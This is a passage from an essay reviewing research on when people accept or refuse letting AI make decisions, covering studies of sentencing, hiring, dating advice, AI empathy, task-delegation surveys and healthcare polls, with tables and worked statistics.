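A calculation supports the German's fear. Suppose that ten employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use one equally accurate system that always gives the same answer, the chance is one in two, because a rejection by one employer means rejection by all. This objection doesn't depend on whether machines can understand or feel, and employers could meet it by using different systems.

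Organisations automate partly to stop staff from favouring people they like, and Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that negotiability, the room to ask for an exception, can bring back unfairness and bias. The American who spoke warmly of a bank manager in the Old West lending to a family he knew did not mention how the manager might treat strangers.

### Prison sentences and meal plans

For *In AI We Trust?* (2019), Ashoori and Weisz collected written explanations from 320 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person read one scenario about setting the length of a prison sentence and another about planning a customer's meals. In some versions the AI decided alone, and in others a judge or chef made the final decision with its help. They also varied details such as whether anyone could inspect the AI's reasoning.

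Several participants wanted AI in sentencing because it has no emotions. One expected it to be reliably fair, whereas a judge might be severe or lenient depending on their feelings. Another approved of removing emotion from the process and would have changed nothing about it.

Others rejected AI because they believed it lacked empathy or compassion. One wrote that AI "is not capable of empathy", that this kind of decision needs empathy, and that the AI should be removed. This participant had read a version in which the judge kept the final decision, so they objected even to an AI that only gave advice. Another said they would have felt that something without a moral compass or compassion was gambling with their life.

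The two groups disagree about what a sentence should depend on, not about the machine. Someone who thinks similar crimes deserve similar sentences will see a judge's sympathy as a source of error, while someone who thinks mercy is part of justice will see it as part of the judge's job. A more capable AI would not settle that disagreement. One participant was drawn to both views, expecting a fair sentence from the AI but uneasy about losing the chance to ask a judge for leniency. Ashoori and Weisz do not report how many people took each side.

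No one mentioned empathy or morality when discussing the meal plan, though one participant complained that the AI would ignore a customer's physical health and nutritional needs. People can therefore object that a machine overlooks their circumstances even in low-stakes decisions, but participants in this study objected to a lack of empathy only when someone's freedom was at stake.

High stakes may not be the only reason. Unlike a meal plan, which a customer buys, a prison sentence is also a punishment that the state imposes on someone who cannot refuse it. To find out whether stakes alone matter, researchers would need to ask about a serious decision that punishes no one, such as choosing a cancer patient's diet.

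The ratings are less extreme than the comments. On a scale from 1 to 4, trustworthiness averaged 2.4 for meal planning and 2.0 for sentencing. It averaged 2.4 when participants read that information about the AI's training and testing would be available, and 2.0 when they read it would not. Leaving the final decision to a human made no detectable difference (2.3 against 2.2). Every version involved AI, though, so the study can't show how people would have rated a judge working without it.

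### Hiring and evaluating workers

Comments show people's reasons but not how much those reasons matter. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) tested the distinction between mechanical and human tasks with a September 2016 experiment in which 228 Americans each read about one workplace decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. Two of the four decisions required what Lee considered mechanical skills: choosing which machine part a factory worker should check, and calling in a barista when a café expected more customers. The other two required human skills: choosing which job applicants to interview, and evaluating a call-centre worker from recordings. In a pilot survey of 21 people, respondents on average expected algorithms to do slightly better at the mechanical tasks and managers to do better at the human ones.

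Participants rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7:

| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning factory work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling a shift | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating a worker | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

Lee had predicted that algorithms would seem fairer than managers at the human tasks, because they have no favourites. Participants instead rated the algorithms less fair, by 1.58 points for hiring and 2.72 for evaluation. They also expected the applicant and the call-centre worker to feel worse about an algorithm's decision than about a manager's.

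Their explanations resemble those from the workshops. They said that a good applicant might not use the right key phrases, and that a computer might misread a joke between an employee and a customer. Some people objected to automated evaluation itself. One thought the applicant "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine", and another called it disrespectful.

For the mechanical tasks, the gaps between manager and algorithm were small enough to be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that people judge the two equally, because about 30 people read each version. For the barista's shift, the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the fairness gap from about 0.6 points in the algorithm's favour to 1.3 in the manager's. Both scored badly on that task, mainly because they gave the barista only a few hours' notice. Lee also cites a laboratory study in which people divided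 up real tasks and considered an algorithm's division less fair than a human one. Dividing tasks is much like assigning factory work, so people may object to an algorithm even on mechanical tasks once they have to live with its decisions.

Lee's categories differ in more than the skills they require, because both human tasks also involve judging a person, while both mechanical tasks involve allocating work. Perhaps people don't want a machine to judge them. Hiring can feel like a judgement of a person's worth, unlike deciding whether an athlete has crossed a line, for which one of the German workshop participants was willing to rely on technology.

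The pilot survey matters for interpreting the refusals, because people who prefer managers may expect them to choose better, which is not algorithm aversion. The law article *Accuracy is not enough* similarly criticizes earlier research for having the human and the algorithm do exactly the same task, which rarely happens in real workplaces. For example, a program that ranks CVs may replace a recruiter who also noticed that a nervous candidate had good ideas. The article's own study found that a perceived mismatch between the task and the algorithm's capabilities drives people's reactions.

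### Dating advice, stock prices and the effect of description

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, similarly distinguished objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective tasks, which are open to interpretation and rely more on opinion or intuition. Their six experiments had over 56,000 participants, and one measured clicks on real Facebook advertisements. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked when the adviser was human and 0.5% when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

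Clicks are stronger evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, but clicking takes almost no effort and doesn't commit anyone to taking the advice. Facebook's advertising system may also have shown the ads to different kinds of people. A dislike of algorithmic dating advice has not kept people away from dating sites. Dietvorst and Bartels point out that millions of Americans use these sites, which rely on algorithms to find potential partners. The algorithm suggests people to meet, and the user still decides whom to date.

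Castelo and colleagues also tried to change how objective a task seemed. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a further test in which they compared two ads for algorithmic dating advice. One only offered the advice, while the other added that studies show objective, quantifiable data to be the best way to choose whom to date. More people clicked on the second ad, which shows that the description affected interest in the algorithm. Neither ad offered a human adviser, so the test can't show whether people came to like the algorithm as much as a human adviser.

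Another experiment used a single task, predicting the future value of a stock index. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. Among participants who first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.36, so the difference almost disappeared.

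This seems to conflict with Bigman and Gray's finding that an emotional voice did little to make HealthComp acceptable as a surgical decision-maker. But HealthComp only claimed to have feelings, whereas Castelo and colleagues gave people evidence that algorithms could do something relevant, such as recognise emotion. The task in Castelo's study was also only to predict prices.

The reframing results suggest that whether a task seems to need intuition depends partly on how it is described. If a sentence or two can make stock prices seem like a matter for algorithms, some refusals in surveys probably depend on the researcher's wording. But Castelo and colleagues found that when a task still seems subjective, people are less likely to believe an algorithm is better at it, even after seeing evidence that it is. A marketer can also call a task objective when it is not, and the extra clicks don't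 show that data is the best way to find a partner.

People want an adviser who cares about them even when the task is objective. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes experiments in which people were more likely to listen to investment advice from a romantic partner than from an AI working alone. Feeling that the adviser cared about their financial well-being mattered more than confidence in the adviser's ability to analyse data. A romantic partner is an unusually caring financial adviser, so the comparison may exaggerate how much people would miss if an AI replaced a stranger at a bank.

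### Polls on hiring and parole

In 2018, Pew asked nearly 4,600 US adults about several uses of algorithms, including two decisions that workshop and survey participants found difficult. According to Courthouse News' *Most Americans Wary of Using Algorithms to Decide Our Fate*, 56% considered it unacceptable to use an algorithm for parole decisions, and 67% said employers should not use one to study candidates during job interviews. Many said that algorithms can't capture nuance, and respondents also mentioned privacy and the loss of a human element.

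Parole drew no more objections than a job interview, even though a wrong parole decision can keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous, so the stakes alone don't seem to explain why people refused. But the interview question was about software that examines a candidate's face to judge honesty and personality. Many people may have found that intrusive or doubted that it works, and they might have objected less to a program that checks qualifications.

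Pew's 56% figure on parole also mixes two kinds of refusal. Pew asked about an algorithm that would estimate an inmate's risk of crime for a parole board, which could treat the estimate as advice. Some respondents may have objected to any use of an algorithm, and others only to relying on it too heavily. In Bigman and Gray's parole experiment, the computer made the decision itself.

Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to think that algorithms would judge creditworthiness fairly, but less likely to think so about parole. People's trust in human discretion presumably depends on how those who exercise it have treated them. An applicant who expects a prejudiced loan officer has less to lose from a fixed rule. But a parole algorithm trained on biased criminal records can reproduce the bias, as several participants in the sentencing study feared.

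Pew asked these questions four years before ChatGPT appeared, so the percentages reflect opinion at that time. Respondents were thinking about scoring systems, and few could have imagined explaining a missed loan payment to a machine that could reply in full sentences.

### Understanding a case and giving someone a hearing

When people say that a decision needs empathy, they can mean that the decider must understand the case. A good housing officer can work out from a tenant's halting account that she lost her job last month, has found another, and can pay by Friday. The officer shows empathy in this sense by getting the tenant's situation right.

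They can also mean that the tenant, who may lose her home, is owed a hearing by someone who knows what fear and shame are like, even if a machine would reach the same decision. She may want the hearing as a form of respect rather than as a way to change the outcome.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides empathy into understanding, "feeling with" someone, and caring. The tenant needs to be understood for the decision to be accurate, but for a hearing she also wants someone to feel with her and care about her.

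Many of the objections in this section are that machines don't understand people's situations well enough. A machine that understood more would help the applicant who misses the key phrases, the patient whose pain a computer can't judge and the customer with special nutritional needs. These objections are performance-based, because they should weaken if a machine demonstrably had that understanding.

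Other remarks are about being heard by a person, and these are closer to objections of principle. A Finnish workshop participant wanted "someone who explains it empathically", not a machine that just tells people they are bad. The applicant in Lee's study who would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine would still have that complaint if the selection were better. One of Ashoori and Weisz's participants knew that human judgement can go wrong but preferred to take that chance, even if the AI's result might be better for them.

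Leniency requires the authority to bend the rules. A clerk who must follow a script may sympathise with a tenant but be unable to give her another week, while a landlord could authorise an AI to grant extensions. Some of the inflexibility that people blame on machines is therefore a choice by the organisation that uses them, and replacing the machines with people would not necessarily change it.

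### What a fluent chatbot can provide

The workshop participants' 2019 assumption that AI would be cold now looks out of date. People who read emotional messages from language models often rate them as warmer than messages from humans. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), human-written replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, while replies from three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 19 effects that found an advantage for AI text of 0.54 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

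In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to compare replies to descriptions of personal experiences. Participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who or what had written each reply. These participants were onlookers, though, and someone in distress might care more about who is answering.

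Experiments that change only the stated author of a reply come closer to separating the wish to be understood from the wish to be heard by a person. Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, labeling AI-generated replies as written by either AI or a human. According to a summary by D3, a research institute at Harvard, the label made little difference when a reply expressed understanding. When a reply expressed shared feeling or care, people rated it higher if they believed a human had written it.

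This suggests that readers will accept understanding from a machine but discount its expressions of feeling. In an experiment that Nautilus describes, the psychologist Anat Perry and her colleagues asked 1,000 people to share a recent emotional experience. Everyone received an AI-generated reply, but the half who believed that a human had written it reported more positive and fewer negative emotions than the others. Since AI wrote every reply, the wording could not explain the difference.

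In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. In the first study, 152 participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply. Undergraduate research assistants had written the replies in the human deck, and ChatGPT had written those in the AI deck. A later study used replies selected for quality, including some by crisis responders, and the fourth study asked participants about experiences from their own lives.

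Across the four studies in *The AI empathy paradox*, participants chose humans over AI 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher and said these made them feel more heard. People saw only replies from the source they had chosen, so those who often picked AI may have been readier to like what it wrote. The preference for humans was modest, and much weaker than the near-unanimous refusal to let HealthComp decide alone on a child's operation.

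A tenant can feel heard by a machine and still think it wrong for the machine to decide whether she keeps her home. Perry's team found that 40% of people said they would wait up to two years for a human's response, which is remarkable even though none of them actually had to wait. This preference fits with surveys in which people are reluctant to delegate emotional support.

More fluent models might not remove that preference. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may write replies that people like even more. But participants in the label experiments rated identical words lower when they believed a machine had written them, so better wording alone would not change that reaction. It might fade if people came to believe that AI can feel, or got used to confiding in it.

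There is better evidence on chatbots' comforting words than on their decisions. None of the empathy experiments gave the chatbot any power over the person it was comforting, and a reply can sound understanding while missing the fact that decides the case. A more direct test would have tenants explain their arrears to either a housing officer or a chatbot, each with the same authority to grant more time. Researchers could then check whether each got the facts right and ask all the tenants, including those refused, whether they were treated with respect.

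## What predicts refusal: two surveys of a hundred tasks

An eviction, a parole hearing and an operation differ in so many ways that asking about one or two of them can't show which feature makes people refuse to delegate. Parole, for example, is risky for the public, but it also seems to call for empathy and has few clear rules. Two surveys got further by asking about a hundred tasks each and checking which features went with refusal. Lubars and Tan (2019) asked how much of each task people would hand over, and Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked how acceptable people found each use of AI. The results seem to conflict on risk, the most obvious reason to refuse, which barely predicted answers in the 2019 survey but strongly predicted them in the 2025 one.

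### From "human only" to "AI only"

Lubars and Tan collected 389 tasks from AI conference papers, news coverage, lists of occupations and everyday life, then narrowed them to 100. The tasks range from brushing your teeth to deciding whether to launch an airstrike. Each respondent saw one task and rated their agreement with statements about it on a five-point scale. They then chose a level of AI involvement, which the researchers scored from 1 ("human only") to 4 ("AI only").

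The statements covered four factors:

- motivation, meaning how enjoyable, valuable or worth mastering the task is (only for respondents who imagined doing it themselves);
- difficulty, including the skills and effort required and how confident the respondent is in the person doing it;
- risk, meaning whether someone must answer for mistakes, whether an unpredictable situation is likely to cause failure, and how much harm failure would do;
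- trust, meaning whether the AI can do the task, whether it would act in the respondent's interests, and whether it needs to explain itself.

Respondents seldom chose "AI only". The most common answer was 2, where the human leads and the AI helps. None of the 100 tasks had an average answer of 3.5 or higher, which would round up to "AI only", and almost half averaged between 2 and 2.5. Among the tasks people imagined doing themselves, jury duty averaged 1.4 and scheduling an important business meeting 3.0.

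People agreed much less about which tasks to hand over. Lubars and Tan measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much people disagree about the same task with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the answers among the tasks:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for shuffled answers. It was 0.174 in the expert version of the survey, where respondents imagined asking a qualified person to do the task, and 0.063 in the personal version. Two people considering the same task in the personal version disagreed about 94% as much as chance would predict. Cleaning your house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks.

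Most respondents wanted a human in charge of most things, but this shared preference doesn't raise alpha because it stays the same from task to task. These figures instead reflect that respondents didn't rank the tasks in the same way.

### Trust, skills and the weak showing of risk

Lubars and Tan calculated the correlation between agreement with each statement and the amount of AI involvement people wanted. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that people who agreed with the statement tended to want less AI involvement.

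| Statement about the task | Personal version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can reliably complete it | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| The AI would protect my interests and values | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| It requires social skills | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| It requires creativity | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| I am confident in the human's ability | not significant | −0.16 |
| An unpredictable situation is likely to make it fail | not significant | −0.14* |
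| Someone must be accountable for mistakes | not significant | −0.12* |
| Failure would do substantial harm | not significant | −0.11* |

\* Not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The correction is necessary because Lubars and Tan ran 25 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant even if there were no real correlations. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result must have a probability below 0.2% of arising by chance. With 497 people in the expert version, a correlation needs to be about 0.14 to pass. The one for unpredictable situations narrowly failed at 0.135. All three risk correlations were in the expected direction, so these results don't show that risk has no effect. But the correlations were very weak. Perceived harm accounted for about 1% of the variation in answers, compared with 35% for the AI's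 perceived ability.

The results for social skills and creativity fit the interviews, in which people wanted humans for tasks that need empathy or have no clear rule. More surprisingly, people who said they would need to understand the AI's reasons were neither more nor less willing to delegate.

Trust was the best predictor, and Wheeler and colleagues' 2026 survey on AI agents produced a similar result. But trust explains less than these results make it seem, because agreeing with "I trust the AI agent's ability to reliably complete the task" is nearly the same as saying you would delegate it. The trust statements also came right before the delegation question, in the same order for everyone, which may have encouraged people to answer consistently.

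Some refusals had little to do with trust or risk. Respondents kept more control over reading bedtime stories to their child (1.8) than over scheduling the business meeting (3.0), although they considered the meeting riskier. They also found the bedtime stories much more rewarding. Each of these averages comes from about five people, so the example only illustrates how motivation might matter. Across the survey, motivation was no better a predictor than risk after the correction.

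### A hundred uses and five moral qualities

Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 589 people in the United States on 100 uses of AI. The sample was representative of the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Half of the uses were personal, such as letting AI manage one's finances, and half were organizational, such as letting it decide asylum cases. Twenty of the 100 were about how people treat AI, such as thanking it or lying to it.

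Each participant considered 12 uses. For each one, they ticked any of five qualities that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated the use from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The researchers had started with 12 qualities and kept the five that best predicted acceptability in a pilot survey.

These were the ten least acceptable uses, with the percentage of participants who ticked each quality:

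| Use | Rating | Risky | Benefit | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides on launching nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94 | 8 | 38 | 62 | 64 |
| AI decides on launching conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97 | 11 | 34 | 64 | 64 |
| A company gives AI false training data to bias it | 1.50 | 57 | 45 | 95 | 34 | 40 |
| An organization forces AI past its safety limits | 1.61 | 93 | 28 | 62 | 42 | 49 |
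| A robot manages childbirth | 1.75 | 89 | 14 | 14 | 75 | 42 |
| Merging a pet with AI to make it smarter | 1.77 | 63 | 10 | 15 | 87 | 10 |
| AI sets criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91 | 20 | 39 | 50 | 62 |
| A robot cares for children | 1.89 | 86 | 15 | 11 | 78 | 47 |
| A romantic relationship with a robot | 1.89 | 42 | 11 | 26 | 97 | 12 |
| A robot performs surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96 | 28 | 24 | 63 | 49 |

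At least 86% of participants called seven of these uses risky. But many people accept AI for uses they consider risky. Letting AI manage personal finances scored 4.25, slightly above the midpoint, although 79% called it risky. Hardly anyone called it dishonest or unnatural. Far fewer people called robot romance risky, but it scored less than half as high.

Two descriptions in the table also specify that no human will check or supervise the AI, and participants may have objected to that. But using AI for customer service "without human involvement" scored 5.12, so leaving humans out does not by itself make a use unacceptable.

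### Predicting a use the model has not seen

A model usually fits the data used to build it better than it predicts anything new. To get a fairer test, Eriksson and colleagues used leave-one-out prediction. They set aside one use, fitted the model to the other 99, and predicted the acceptability of the missing use from its five qualities. After repeating this for every use, they could compare all 100 predictions with the actual averages:

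variance explained = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the overall average)

Predictions based on the five qualities scored 0.914, where guessing the overall average every time would score about 0 and perfect predictions would score 1. The five qualities therefore explained 91.4% of the variance. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so the other three also accounted for a good part of people's judgement.

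The researchers also fitted separate models to the 40 personal and 40 organizational uses that were not about the treatment of AI. Each coefficient below is the predicted change in the rating if the share of people ticking that quality rose from 0% to 100%.

| | Personal uses | Organizational uses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 3.90 | 5.92 |
| Risky | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Creates benefit | 2.72 | 1.05* |
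| Dishonest | −1.16 | −2.27 |
| Unnatural | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.11* | −0.99 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Criminal sentencing without human review is an organizational use, so its predicted rating is:

5.92 − (1.64 × 0.91) + (1.05 × 0.20) − (2.27 × 0.39) − (2.62 × 0.50) − (0.99 × 0.62) ≈ 1.83

The actual rating was 1.85. This calculation is an easier test than a leave-one-out prediction, because sentencing was one of the 40 uses that determined the coefficients.

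The same formula predicts 5.71 for using AI to create employees' work schedules, which participants rated 5.70. Risk accounts for the largest share of the 3.88-point gap between the two predictions, at 1.28 points. The other two thirds comes from unnaturalness (0.92), dishonesty (0.77), benefit (0.66) and accountability (0.25).

The 91.4% may be inflated, because the same people ticked the qualities and rated the acceptability within a few minutes. Someone appalled by a robot midwife might tick "risky" and "dishonest" just to show disapproval. As a check, Eriksson and colleagues separated the people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, and averaged the two groups' views of its qualities. With these more neutral measures, the qualities explained 46.6% of the variance. This test is severe, since it also discards cases where people reject a use because they see more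 risk in it.

Supporters and opponents broadly agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69), but much less on which were more beneficial (0.20). They may disagree more about whether a use does any good than about whether it is dangerous.

### Why risk looks weak in one survey and strong in the other

The two surveys measured different risks. Lubars and Tan asked whether failing at the task would do harm, no matter who did it. An operation, for example, can go wrong even with a human surgeon. Eriksson and colleagues asked whether using AI for the task was risky, which also covers doubts about the AI. The earlier survey would have recorded some of that risk as a lack of trust.

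The two surveys also gave respondents different ways to express worry. In Lubars and Tan's survey, someone who feared a serious mistake could keep a human in charge and still want an AI to help catch errors. Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending averaged 1.8 on their scale, close to the option where the human leads and the AI assists. Eriksson and colleagues' descriptions usually fixed the AI's role, so anyone worried about automated sentencing could only give it a low rating. People may also find a use acceptable for others without wanting it for themselves.

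Averaging also made a large difference. Lubars and Tan correlated individual answers, while Eriksson and colleagues predicted the average of about 70 ratings for each use, which cancels out most of the raters' individual quirks. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The model can therefore predict the public's average rating of a use much better than it can predict any one person's rating.

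A rough calculation shows how individual answers can hide an effect of risk. Suppose that riskier tasks really do attract less delegation, with a strong correlation of −0.8 between the tasks' true averages. Treat alpha as the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks, which is approximately right, and assume that the share is the same for ratings of risk. If risk makes no difference among people considering the same task, the correlation in individual answers would be:

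−0.8 × √(0.174 × 0.174) ≈ −0.14

Lubars and Tan found correlations between −0.11 and −0.14 in the expert version. With the personal version's alpha of 0.063, the calculation gives −0.05, which is too small to detect with 495 people. Their results are therefore compatible with a strong effect of risk across tasks but don't demonstrate one.

By the same reasoning, differences between tasks could produce a correlation between trust and delegation of at most √0.174, or about 0.42, in the expert version, even if everyone agreed exactly on how far to trust AI with each task. The actual correlation was 0.59, so part of it must come from differences between people, with those who trust AI more delegating more of the same task. Since each respondent saw only one task, Lubars and Tan could not tell whether these people trust AI in general or only with that task.

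The six years between the surveys may also matter. Most respondents in 2019 had never talked to a capable chatbot, and by 2025 many people used one at work. But the surveys used different samples and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of time.

The differences in wording and averaging are enough to explain the apparent conflict. Risk seems to predict refusal when it means the danger of letting AI do a task. There is much less evidence that people refuse to delegate a task merely because failure would be serious, and many people want an AI's help with such tasks.

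### Benefit and risk in Germany

In a German survey, perceived benefit mattered more than perceived risk. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, asked 1,100 people about 71 things AI might do within ten years. Each participant rated 15 of them on how likely, personally risky, useful and positive they were. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

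Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.5% of the variance in the scenarios' average positivity ratings. The standardized coefficients were −0.490 for risk and +0.672 for benefit. At the same level of risk, a scenario with perceived benefit one standard deviation higher has a predicted rating about two thirds of a standard deviation higher. Whether people expected a scenario to come true made no significant difference.

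Most scenarios with AI in a position of authority got poor ratings. AI that decides about people's deaths scored −51.4, AI that makes political decisions scored −50.2, and AI that administers justice scored −43.3. People were more positive about AI that makes medical diagnoses (+16.0) than about AI that decides on medical treatments (−15.1). They saw the treatment decisions as both riskier and less useful, so we can't tell from this comparison whether risk or usefulness mattered more.

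The preference for human authority also appeared in a question about regulation. When Brauner and colleagues asked what the most important focus of AI governance should be, 45.3% chose human control and supervision. Transparency came second with 13.0%.

The finding on benefit warrants caution because asking whether something is useful is very close to asking whether it is positive, and the two averages correlated at 0.904. People also gave each scenario only a quick rating on each scale. This produced some odd results, such as AI that decides on hiring, promotions and terminations (−45.5) scoring slightly worse than AI that destroys humanity (−43.4).

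In *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, Dolan (2025) quotes Brauner as saying that developers or policymakers who want more acceptance might do better to highlight tangible benefits than to reduce risks. Brauner called the finding controversial, given the real dangers. The survey does not show that this approach would work, because it did not test whether learning about a new benefit changes people's minds. Eriksson and colleagues' coefficients also suggest that whether it worked would depend on the use. Benefit had a larger coefficient than risk for personal uses but a smaller one for organizational uses, where the people affected by the AI often did not choose to use it.

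The results may also be partly specific to Germany. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) describes using the same 71 scenarios in Germany and China. Brauner told Dolan that a small comparison of German and Chinese students had found different trade-offs between risk and benefit, though the sample was not representative of either country.

Respondents' characteristics predicted much less than those of the scenarios. Age, gender, readiness for technology and readiness for AI together explained only about 7% of the differences in how positively people rated the scenarios overall. Trust in AI with a particular task, a strong predictor in Lubars and Tan's survey, evidently depends on more than comfort with technology.

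### Education, official risk levels and people's reasons

All three surveys relied on respondents' own judgments of risk. In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) instead chose ten uses of AI by outside criteria. Five would replace a human worker, in jobs requiring different levels of education. The other five were personal health tools at different risk levels under the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI more strictly where it could do more harm.

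The 197 participants each considered either the jobs or the health tools. They said whether such a technology should be developed and whether they would use it. Mun and colleagues scored "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and their averages work out to these percentages:

| AI system | Education or risk level | Should be developed | Would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketer | No requirement | 63% | 46% |
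| Interviewer for government benefits | High school | 58% | 61% |
| IT support specialist | Some college | 83% | 89% |
| Elementary school teacher | Bachelor's degree | 38% | 43% |
| Lawyer | Doctoral or professional degree | 52% | 56% |
| Healthy food swaps | Low | 90% | 79% |
| Nutrition planner | Limited to low | 93% | 85% |
| Summaries of health information | Limited | 89% | 80% |
| Lifestyle coach | High to limited | 81% | 70% |
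| Medical advice before a consultation | High | 67% | 62% |

Support for development fell by about 4 percentage points with each step up in education and 5.5 points with each step up in risk. The education figure is not very meaningful because support varies erratically from job to job and, with only five jobs, the result depends heavily on the unpopular AI teacher. Education also had no detectable effect on whether people would use the service.

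Support for the health tools declines more steadily as risk rises. Participants did not assign the risk levels, so they could not have exaggerated a tool's risk because they disliked it. The result is therefore useful independent evidence that risk matters, although the five tools also differ in what they do. Two thirds of participants still wanted someone to develop the riskiest tool. It would offer advice before a medical consultation, so a doctor could be involved afterward.

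Mun and colleagues also asked participants to explain their answers. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort the explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, such as pointing out that the AI would save time, and rule-based reasoning, which treats the use of AI as right or wrong in itself. They checked its sorting against 100 explanations that humans had classified. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in 91% of the explanations about IT support. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the AI teacher (30%) and the AI lawyer (22%), the two systems with the least support. Participants who used rule-based reasoning were less likely to support development.

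Some of these objections may not be matters of principle, because the rules behind them rest on beliefs about what AI can do. One participant opposed a system because "it would not have human sympathy", which could be an objection to how well it would perform. Participants also had to say what would reverse their decision, and only about 7% of answers gave no condition, for instance because the person would never change their mind. For the health tools, people most often mentioned how well the system works. For the jobs, they mentioned effects on society, including the loss of work for humans, slightly more often than how well the system works.

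A benefit to society was also the most common condition for accepting the AI teacher. One participant who already supported it was thinking of bedridden children who could otherwise miss elementary school.

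## Medical decisions: who makes the final call

Two thirds of Mun and colleagues' participants wanted someone to develop an AI tool whose advice patients could take to a consultation, where a doctor would still accept or reject it. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Yam and colleagues asked more directly who should make the final decision. For each of eight healthcare tasks, respondents could say they were open to AI doing it alone, were open to AI doing it with a final review by a human, or wanted AI to have no part in it.

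### Translation, scans, diagnoses and insurance claims

Respondents were most open to AI translating for a patient and least open to AI deciding insurance claims:

| Task | AI on its own | AI with human review | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Deciding insurance claims | 5% | about 37% | 46% |

The 37% is an estimate based on the share of each major ethnic group that Pew reported as open to AI in claims decisions. Weighting these shares by the groups' approximate sizes gives about 42% overall, and subtracting the 5% who would let AI decide alone leaves 37%. For each task, about a tenth of respondents gave none of the three answers.

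Even for translation, 64% either wanted a human to review the AI's work or wanted no AI at all. This is understandable, since a doctor and a patient who share no language might not notice that the AI has mistranslated an allergy. Most of this group would accept AI translation with human review, but for insurance claims, more people wanted no AI than would accept it with review.

People supported using AI for the other tasks more than for claims but less than for translation. Solid majorities were open to AI scheduling appointments, and about half or more would let it analyse or explain scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the results. Fewer were open to AI making diagnoses, and Yam and colleagues call views of AI diagnosing alone "similarly tepid" to those on claims.

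Most people answered "uncomfortable" to Pew's separate question about comfort, which did not mention review. Gallup asked about a larger role for AI and found more comfort. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions as long as a clinician could review and override them. The promise of an override is the most likely reason for the difference, although the two polls also differed in other ways.

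### Why people resist AI in insurance decisions

People are more willing to let AI read a scan for tumours than decide whether an insurer pays for cancer treatment. Danger to life doesn't explain the difference, because a missed tumour and a refusal to pay can both kill a patient.

A better explanation may be that people distrust insurers. At least half of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle AI in healthcare, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a local news report. Only 25% had so little confidence in doctors. An insurer saves money by wrongly refusing a claim, at least if the patient doesn't appeal, whereas a doctor seldom gains from misreading a scan. Human review would not reassure people who distrust insurers, because the reviewer would probably work for the insurer.

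But distrust of insurers can't be the whole explanation. In Dietvorst and Bartels' experiments, the human employee and the algorithm worked for the same fictional insurer, yet customers were more inclined to leave if the algorithm decided whether to cover a medicine. Some may have hoped that an employee would listen. Deciding on coverage can require knowing much more about a patient than translating for her does. If her insurer will pay only for the cheaper of two drugs, she may need to explain that it made her ill last year, and she may doubt that software would take this into account.

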